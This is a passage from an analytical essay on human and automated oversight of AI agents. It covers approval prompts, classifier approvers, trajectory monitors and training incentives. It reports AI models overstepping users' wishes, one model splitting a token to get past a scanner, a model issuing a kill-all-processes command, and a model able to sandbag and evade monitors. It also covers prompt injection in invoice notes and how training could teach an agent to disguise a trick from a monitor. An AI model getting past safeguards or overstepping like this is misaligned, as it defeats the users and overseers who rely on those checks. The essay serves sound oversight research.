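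The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases than on the planted commands. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

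Independent tests of other automated approvers are another reason for caution about the 89%. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared six existing systems with one of their own. On one benchmark, the best of the six allowed a harmful outcome in 14.8% of cases. On another, which they built to put the harm inside the tools a command calls, the best of the six allowed a harmful outcome in 35.3%. An approver that reads only the command "python3 setup.py", whether a person or a program, can't see what the script will do.

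Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

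### Habit, context and confidence

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with people getting used to prompts and no longer reading them. Salerno and colleagues' survey also suggests this. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar permissions.

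Yet 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Some may well do so, but these are self-reports, and Anthropic's testers show how far people's behaviour can fall short of what they report.

Developers can reasonably choose not to read every prompt. If a developer gets 100 prompts a day and needs 30 seconds to judge each one properly, she spends 50 minutes on them, and on most days she finds nothing wrong. Another of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent to work faster. But a developer who saves her attention for unusual requests has to recognize them without reading closely.

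More time and information don't solve the problem on their own. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people each worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could read the code, run it and question the agent for as long as they liked. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

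Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example showed nothing wrong. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the customer would still have owed money when the balance should have been zero. Participants ran a test of this kind that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't see what the result meant.

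Participants who missed a defect usually didn't suspect it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. After learning how they had done in the first three tasks, they found more of the defects in the next three, but their confidence didn't change significantly. Reviewing a finished program differs from approving a command, so the 39% figure is weak evidence of how many bad commands people would catch. But it makes it harder to believe that people would catch nearly everything if they slowed down.

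*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence with an agent that uses a web browser. Its three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

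In the second study, participants judged tasks that the agent had already finished. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants recognized the fewest wrong answers, 39%, when they saw a flowchart, the display that most emphasized the steps. They recognized 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

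The third study tested an improved display based on that list. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display, and the group was too small for that difference to be meaningful. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). This suggests that a clearer record of the agent's work can make people more confident without making them better at judging it.

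Experienced developers also look for substitutes for a full review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked and skimmed its output afterwards. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, an assumption that would lead them to miss the silent defects in the programming experiment. Some trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least, such as an unfamiliar programming language.

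Practice varied, and one developer reported reading and approving every line of code for serious projects. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues think is one reason they saw little need to watch them. Someone who leaves an agent running for a day can't rely on the task being small.

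### Approving a plan instead

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

It is plausible that people catch more danger in plans than in single commands, but they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A developer may want a different library or a simpler design, whereas whether to run a routine command is seldom a matter of taste. To show that people catch more danger in plans, someone would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with single commands.

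A plan does make it easier to spot harm that builds up over several steps. If the plan is to put an extract from the customer records in a shared folder and then invite a contractor to that folder, the reader sees both steps together. An approver who gets the two requests an hour apart, with 40 others in between, has to remember the first one to see the connection.

This helps only if the plan mentions both steps and the agent follows it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often assumed this and treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done. One said of the work between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between." But many decisions arise only during the work. In the aquarium task, the agent found a web page with separate prices for residents of Washington State and assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed. Nobody could have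 caught this assumption by reading the plan beforehand, because the agent hadn't made it yet.

### Whether fewer prompts would restore attention

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, an obvious remedy is to ask only about the actions that matter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a version of this with 113 people without a professional software background. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

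One group decided whether to allow each action. A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories went ahead automatically. A third group relied on a model to review each action.

The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, and the remaining prompts were about things people usually care about. But the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that decided on every action. Members of the group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action.

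Yan's comparison of these approval rates was exploratory, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer prompts made people less careful. It is still evidence against the idea that fewer prompts are enough to make people careful. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

The people who decided on every action in this experiment refused about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but two differences may help explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and seven of the 18 requests should have been refused, so participants often saw that the agent could overstep. Anthropic's testers had to find a single planted command among ordinary requests.

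The programming experiment hints that such reminders work, but that a single success by the agent may be enough to end their effect. When a task with a hidden defect came right after one the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent had done another task correctly in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

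So better-chosen prompts might help if a large share of them were for actions that should be refused. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. In the simulation, fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. But this approval fatigue is an assumption of the simulation, so the results can't show how real people would respond.

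Someone or something also has to choose which actions to show a person for approval. If a classifier chooses, the person never sees the actions it wrongly labels safe. In Anthropic's test, there were 116 such actions, and the testers had caught only six of them, so leaving them out would have made little difference. It could matter more when a harm takes several steps, because someone who knows the background might worry about a request that the classifier labels safe.

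### Gaps in the evidence

Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the five user studies measured how often people catch a trajectory-level failure while approving its steps. Anthropic's testers could have recognized the planted command from its text alone. An approver can't recognize a problem from the 23rd purchase of $450 alone, so she would probably catch it even less often than the testers caught the command, unless the prompt shows the running total. Participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues judged selected requests rather than supervising an agent for hours.

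None of these studies tests experienced developers with planted commands on their own projects, where a mistake would have consequences for them. Such a test would show how much of the 86% miss rate comes from the artificial setting. A longer version could follow the same people for weeks, since habits formed over months of harmless prompts may be stronger than those formed in one session. It could also vary how often a dangerous command appears. If people catch most dangerous commands when one request in three is bad, but almost none when one in 1,000 is, they will catch the smallest share from the most reliable agents.

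## What an overseer needs to know about the whole trajectory

To judge steps like the 23rd purchase or the contractor's invitation, an approver needs information about the rest of the run.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* writes a rule for judging an action as a function of four things:

π(A, P, s*, Σ)

Here A is the agent's identity and registered purpose, P is its path so far, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action breaks the rule. Ordinary access control uses only A and the type of action, so it has the same limits as a monitor with no memory.

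P and Σ may contain thousands of entries, too many to read before each approval. The entries the approver needs depend on how steps can combine into a failure.

### Six kinds of information

Some failures appear only when amounts are added together, so the approver needs running totals. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, checks each payment against daily, weekly and monthly limits, and counts money the agent has reserved but not yet spent. If the company recorded the $3,000 installation fee as reserved before buying the $8,000 machine, the purchase would bring the total to $11,000, and a $10,000 limit would block it. But when an agent has several spending policies, a payment goes through if any one of them allows it, so one loose policy can override stricter ones.

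Access and irreversible changes also add up. If an agent asks for slightly wider access every day, an overseer who only compares one day with the next can miss how much it has gained. A list of everything the agent can now reach would show this. Similarly, if a server has three backups and an agent deletes one each time the disk fills up, the three requests look alike, but approving the third leaves no backup to restore from.

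Other failures depend on where information came from and who will see it. In an example from *MemTX* (2026), a paper on agents' shared memory, an agent at a lender reads an applicant's credit history and bank statements, which only the underwriting team may see. Later, another agent uses the same records to produce a risk score for an outside partner. Each step is reasonable on its own. To find the violation, an approver has to compare who may read the score with who may read the records behind it. The second agent declares which records it used, but the approver can't rely on every agent to do so.

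The approver also has to see the contents of a message. In a test from *MasDrift* (2026), the user wanted to review the findings of a data audit before anyone sent an external notice. Three agents sent a notice anyway. One only referred to the draft, while the other two wrote out the findings, including which customers had which kinds of sensitive data on file. An approver who saw only the type of action and the recipient couldn't have told these notices apart.

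A step can complete something that earlier steps began, such as the leak of the customer records. To prevent such leaks, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that once an agent has read a confidential document, it should either lose permission to send anything outside the company or have such messages referred to the user. Withdrawing permission requires no judgement about individual messages, but it also blocks harmless ones.

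A step can also make a later failure possible. Opening the second electricity account causes no failure by itself, but it lets the agent move the meters. To foresee this, the approver needs to know the remaining plan. She also needs it to judge whether a refusal would leave something half finished, such as a database migration, and to notice when the agent departs from the plan so she can ask why.

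Many of an agent's choices never appear in a plan or a request. The agent that compared the prices of aquarium passes estimated the price of a child's pass without asking anyone. A list of such choices would show an overseer which results depend on a guess.

The agent's own history may also leave out something important. If two agents share the $10,000 budget and each spends $6,000, each history shows spending within the limit, although the total is $12,000. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of a financial institution that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain information related to the deal, and the advisory agent then holds that information alongside the restricted data. Neither agent has broken a rule of its own, so an overseer could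 detect the violation only from a record covering both.

### What the approver would learn about the customer records

Suppose the agent preparing the sales report asks to invite the contractor to its folder. With some invented details, this is what each kind of information might tell the approver:

| Information | What she would learn |
|---|---|
| Running totals | The agent has spent and deleted nothing. One outsider would gain access to 14 files. |
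| Origin and destination of information | One of the 14 files is an extract from the customer records, which outsiders may not see. |
| What the step completes or makes possible | The contractor would have the extract and could keep a copy. |
| Remaining plan | The contractor only needs to check the charts. |
| Choices the agent didn't mention | The agent put the extract in the same folder as the charts. |
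| Other sessions and agents | Another agent saves customer lists to this folder every Friday. |

Knowing where the extract came from is enough reason for her to refuse the invitation. The other facts help her decide what to do instead. The contractor needs only the charts, so the agent could move the extract elsewhere and then invite him. But the other agent would still add a customer list to the folder on Friday, so it is safer to share the charts in a new folder.

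The order of the steps affects when she needs this information. If the agent invites the contractor first and adds the extract an hour later, the leak happens when the agent saves a file. A gate that requires approval only for invitations and messages to outsiders wouldn't cover that save.

### Showing the consequence of a step

Hossain and colleagues tested whether this kind of information improves people's decisions. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file's name is unremarkable.

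The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces. The simplest briefly described the proposed action. Another added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The fourth interface, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the consequence of approving. It put the user's instructions at the top, exactly as written. Next to the history and the details of the transfer, it displayed a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Participants could open the events behind this statement, but they had to judge for themselves whether the transfer broke the user's instructions.

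Each participant made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that should have been refused.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
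| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organizing those facts by consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain because only 20 people used each interface. After adjusting for differences such as task length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that people using the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those using the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also can't rule out that the ledger made people refuse noticeably more legitimate requests.

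People took about five seconds less per decision with the ledger than with the log, but they found reading the evidence about equally demanding in both, and much more demanding than reading the short description.

The ledger also made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. The numbers are small, but approvers most need help with these cases. Suppose an agent turns customer records into an extract, the extract into a table, and the table into a slide. A single statement that the slide comes from customer records may not convince someone who sees only a slide. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain as a diagram or explaining it step by step.

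Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the study doesn't show whether people would keep reading the ledger if unsafe requests were rare.

The study also assumed that the statements about consequences were correct. In practice, software has to work them out, so the researchers separately tested the monitor that would do this. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six. They then removed parts of it to see which ones mattered for violations that depend on earlier events:

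| Version of the monitor | Such violations detected |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86% |
| Without the links between files and their sources | 60% |
| Without the user's instructions | 38% |
| Without the accumulated record of earlier events | 20% |

Without the user's instructions, the monitor also raised false alarms in 12.5% of harmless cases, compared with about 4% with them. A general warning that a file contains sensitive data is a poor substitute for knowing what the user has forbidden. The test cases were variants of 24 scripted attacks, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of attack. Detection fell to 75% against a strategy designed to evade the monitor, and to 64% when some events were missing from the record.

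Hossain and colleagues propose that the monitor block clear violations and, when it lacks evidence, send the case to a person and state what is missing. Approvers would then focus on the cases the software can't decide.

### Finding the choices nobody mentioned

A ledger can trace files automatically, but nothing automatically records the choices an agent made without telling anyone. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI monitors can find such choices and point to the evidence. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each, all from software development.

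For the part called SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from the description of a finished program. The program still follows those requirements, so it contains decisions that the description doesn't mention. For example, a program that ranks AI models must have a rule for scoring unanswered questions, and changing that rule can reverse the ranking. The monitor has to find those decisions and the code that implements them.

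SilentSwap pairs each original description with a program changed in five places. The changed programs contradict their descriptions but still pass their existing tests. For example, a program might accept answers with a similar meaning where its description requires an exact match. A reviewer who relied on the tests, as many of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did, would miss all of these changes.

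FeedbackTrace uses records of real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. A monitor gets the record up to the objection and must identify the choice the agent should have asked the user about. In one example, the agent's clean-up routine risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Eight language models served as monitors. On FeedbackTrace, with the original record, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Two other language models scored the monitors' explanations of the changes in SilentSwap, giving scores from 0.13 to 0.69 out of 1.

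The researchers also tried rearranging the material. For a session record, a program that uses no language model groups each request with the actions and responses that followed it, and keeps a link to the original text. With this change, all eight models improved on FeedbackTrace, and their scores ranged from 37% to 61%.

Longer records were harder. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with a correct piece of evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. The rearranged version raised the latter figure by about 11 points. So a monitor can have the whole record and still overlook the choice that matters, and this is more likely on long tasks, where people most need a monitor.

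FeedbackTrace may also make the problem look easier than it is. It includes only choices that users noticed without a monitor, so it leaves out the ones nobody noticed, which a monitor would be most useful for finding.

Sun and colleagues also built a review of this kind into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It looks for gaps in the plan, changes to the plan, and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. In one task, the agent switched to a backup method after a failure, which changed how it randomized the experiment. The review caught the change, reported it to the user and restored the original procedure. In another, the agent had added examples from the validation data to the training data, which made an apparent gain in performance meaningless. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it. The researchers had adapted the tasks from known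 problems, so the results show that such a review can help, but not how often it would.

### A monitor that can pause the run

OpenAI's July 2026 monitor reviews a trajectory while the agent is still working. The company's long-running model had got past a scanner by splitting an access token into two disguised fragments and joining them when the program ran. Splitting and joining text is ordinary in programming, but here it looks like an attempt to evade the scanner to someone who knows that the scanner had just blocked the token.

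The monitor reads everything the agent has done so far and checks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the record and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The user therefore gets a request only when there is reason for suspicion. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the monitor had done.

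OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it doesn't publish the number of runs or the share of misaligned actions caught. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour, because its actions are partly random and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly.

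In one of the three misses that OpenAI describes, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on the machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. It isn't clear whether OpenAI rated this low in severity because of the command itself or because it failed. An overseer deciding whether to let the command run would not have known that it would time out.

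OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less often. In the first weeks after restoring access, it saw no serious circumvention. This is encouraging, but OpenAI might also have missed any circumvention that the monitor failed to recognize.

A monitor can see every step and still fail to recognize which combinations are dangerous. *SciTrace* (2026) reports such a failure in a system that checks the trajectories of scientific agents. An agent auditing a research institution made three data requests that together linked employees' identities to their research and pay. The system let the requests pass because it had been designed around a different pattern, in which an agent retrieves information about a substance, makes the substance and then improves it. A general-purpose language model later classified the run as unsafe.

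### What a complete history leaves out

Even a complete history doesn't show what will happen next. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared supervising a run as it happens with diagnosing it afterwards. Its agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records in a simulated online shop. In the live version, a supervising AI model received a record of the run so far before each irreversible action. It could replace one action per run and had no information about whether the run would fail. In the diagnosis version, the model received a record of the whole run, was told that it had failed, and chose one action to replace from anywhere in the run.

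The researchers then restored the simulation to the chosen point, made the replacement, and ran the agent from there five times. They did the same with the agent's original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action, so the supervisor gets no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway.

On the same 62 failed runs, GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards and 30.6 when it supervised them live. As a live supervisor, it tended to intervene early by making the agent look something up, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. Canale and Soulis found no clear difference for the other three models tested both ways. Hindsight therefore isn't always a large advantage, at least for honest mistakes in a simulated shop.

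Live supervision had limits even without such a gap. Each of the five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and interfered with between one and eight of the 25 successful ones. They could apparently tell that something was wrong, but it is harder to choose the step and the correction that will save a run, and the best supervisor raised the success rate on failing runs by only 45.5 points.

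To judge a step by what it leads to, an overseer needs a forecast or a simulation. Canale and Soulis could restore their shop exactly, because the same actions always produced the same results. OpenAI couldn't do this for its own replays, and nobody can rewind a company to see how the contractor would have used the folder. A forecast can still help, for example by showing that another agent is due to save a customer list on Friday. But the approver then has to decide how much to trust the forecast, as she did when judging whether a safe continuation existed.

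The record may not even describe the present correctly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that important facts can be hidden, delayed or out of date even when an agent has screenshots, logs and replies from its tools. For example, a colleague might add a confidential file to the folder after the agent last checked it but before the approver decides. The approver could then read the whole record and still be wrong about what the folder contains.

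### Who writes the summary

No approver can read a record of thousands of steps before each decision, so someone or something has to shorten it. One way is to keep a few values and update them after each step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests values such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched, whether a person has approved an earlier step, and the number of steps so far. These values hold all the history needed to check the rules the paper lists. They take little computation to maintain and need no AI to interpret them, but they cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

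A language model can summarize much more, including choices that no counter would record, but the overseer then depends on that model. If the summary leaves out the extract from the customer records, an approver who reads every word of it will still approve the invitation. Hossain and colleagues warn that a wrong but confident summary could encourage the overreliance their interface is meant to prevent. They want a further study that gives people false or incomplete summaries and measures how often they notice the errors or omissions.

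Links to the original events help with this. If the summary says the attachment came from raw invoice rows, an approver can check by opening the event in which the agent copied them. But the summary won't link to events it leaves out. To find those, she would have to read parts of the record that the summary doesn't point to, perhaps chosen at random, or get a second summary from a different source.

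The agent's own account is an especially risky source because the agent may have misunderstood its work or have something to hide. Hossain and colleagues' monitor therefore never reads that account and relies on the recorded calls and their effects. This protects the facts about files and recipients from the agent's mistakes or deception, but leaves the monitor without any explanation of why the agent acted.

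### When the reasoning doesn't reveal the intent

Reading a model's reasoning is the most direct way to learn what a series of steps is for. It would have worked on OpenAI's long-running model, which wrote openly that it was trying to get around the scanner. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information.

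When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and therefore thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

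The decline extends beyond results about deliberate evasion. According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's standard monitoring evaluations also found less incriminating information in Astra's reasoning than in that of earlier models. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

This affects how to read OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Better behaviour would explain the difference, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also suggest that Astra behaves better. But if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, a model that wrote less about its misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags.

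An overseer can still judge a good deal without knowing the agent's intent. The contractor gets the customer records whether the agent meant to leak them or just saved a file in a convenient place. Intent matters more for what comes next. Moving the extract solves the problem if it was in the folder by accident, but an agent that wanted the contractor to have it may look for another way to send it.

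### Why information for stopping is dangerous as a reward

Using this much information about a run to reward an agent has a different effect from using it to stop the agent. An overseer may want to do both, because it seems wasteful to stop an agent from moving the meters to a second electricity account without teaching it anything.

In the electricity example, the honest plan with sensors earned 10 points over two steps and the second account earned 50. Suppose a monitor that reads the whole run detects the trick in 90% of the runs that use it. If the monitor only stops runs and doesn't affect training, it blocks nine attempts in ten. The agent may try another way within the same run, as OpenAI's model did, but its tendency to use the trick doesn't change.

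Suppose the developers use the monitor in ordinary training, so that runs it flags earn nothing and other runs keep their points. The trick earns 0.1 × 50 = 5 points on average, less than the 10 points the sensors earn, so training discourages it. But any version of the trick that escapes the monitor more than 20% of the time earns over 10 points on average, and training reinforces it. For example, the agent might open five small accounts, name each after a real department, and move a few meters at a time.

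Training reinforces every step that contributes to this disguise, including the choice of names long before any meter moves. This restores the incentive that MONA removes, because the agent again gains by preparing early to fool the monitor later. The monitor may still recognize 90% of runs that use the original trick but miss most of the runs the agent now produces.

Letting the overseer revise her rating of a step after seeing the result has a similar effect, as in the loan experiment with the untrained copy. If she lowers the rating for opening an account whenever she later notices a hack, the agent learns to prefer first steps that lead to hacks she doesn't notice.

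So during training, the overseer can safely use information from before the step she is rating, but not from after it. When she rates step 12, she can see the running totals, the origin of every file and what other agents have done up to that point. Under MONA, the agent had nothing to gain at step 5 by falsifying this history, because its reward for step 5 didn't depend on how she would rate step 12. She can also use her own forecast of what step 12 will lead to, but she shouldn't see what happened at step 13. If she is only deciding whether to stop the run at step 20, she can use everything that has happened so far, provided her decision doesn't change the rewards for earlier steps.

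That condition is easy to break by accident. If a gate operates during an agent's ordinary training, a blocked run earns no further reward, and training passes the lost reward back to earlier steps. Discarding the flagged runs doesn't solve the problem either, because ordinary training still reinforces the hacks the monitor missed. These effects should be much weaker with MONA, because each step keeps the reward it received at the time.

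Developers will still want to learn from what their monitors catch. OpenAI used the failures of its long-running model to build new evaluations, and it reports that improving on them led to safer behaviour in use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. Developers can do both without rewarding a run for getting past the monitor. But if a company repeatedly keeps whichever version of a model triggers the fewest alarms, it selects for long-run results, like the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Some of the versions it keeps may just be better at avoiding detection. A company can reduce this risk by using at least one monitor only to stop runs, and keeping it out of both training and model selection.
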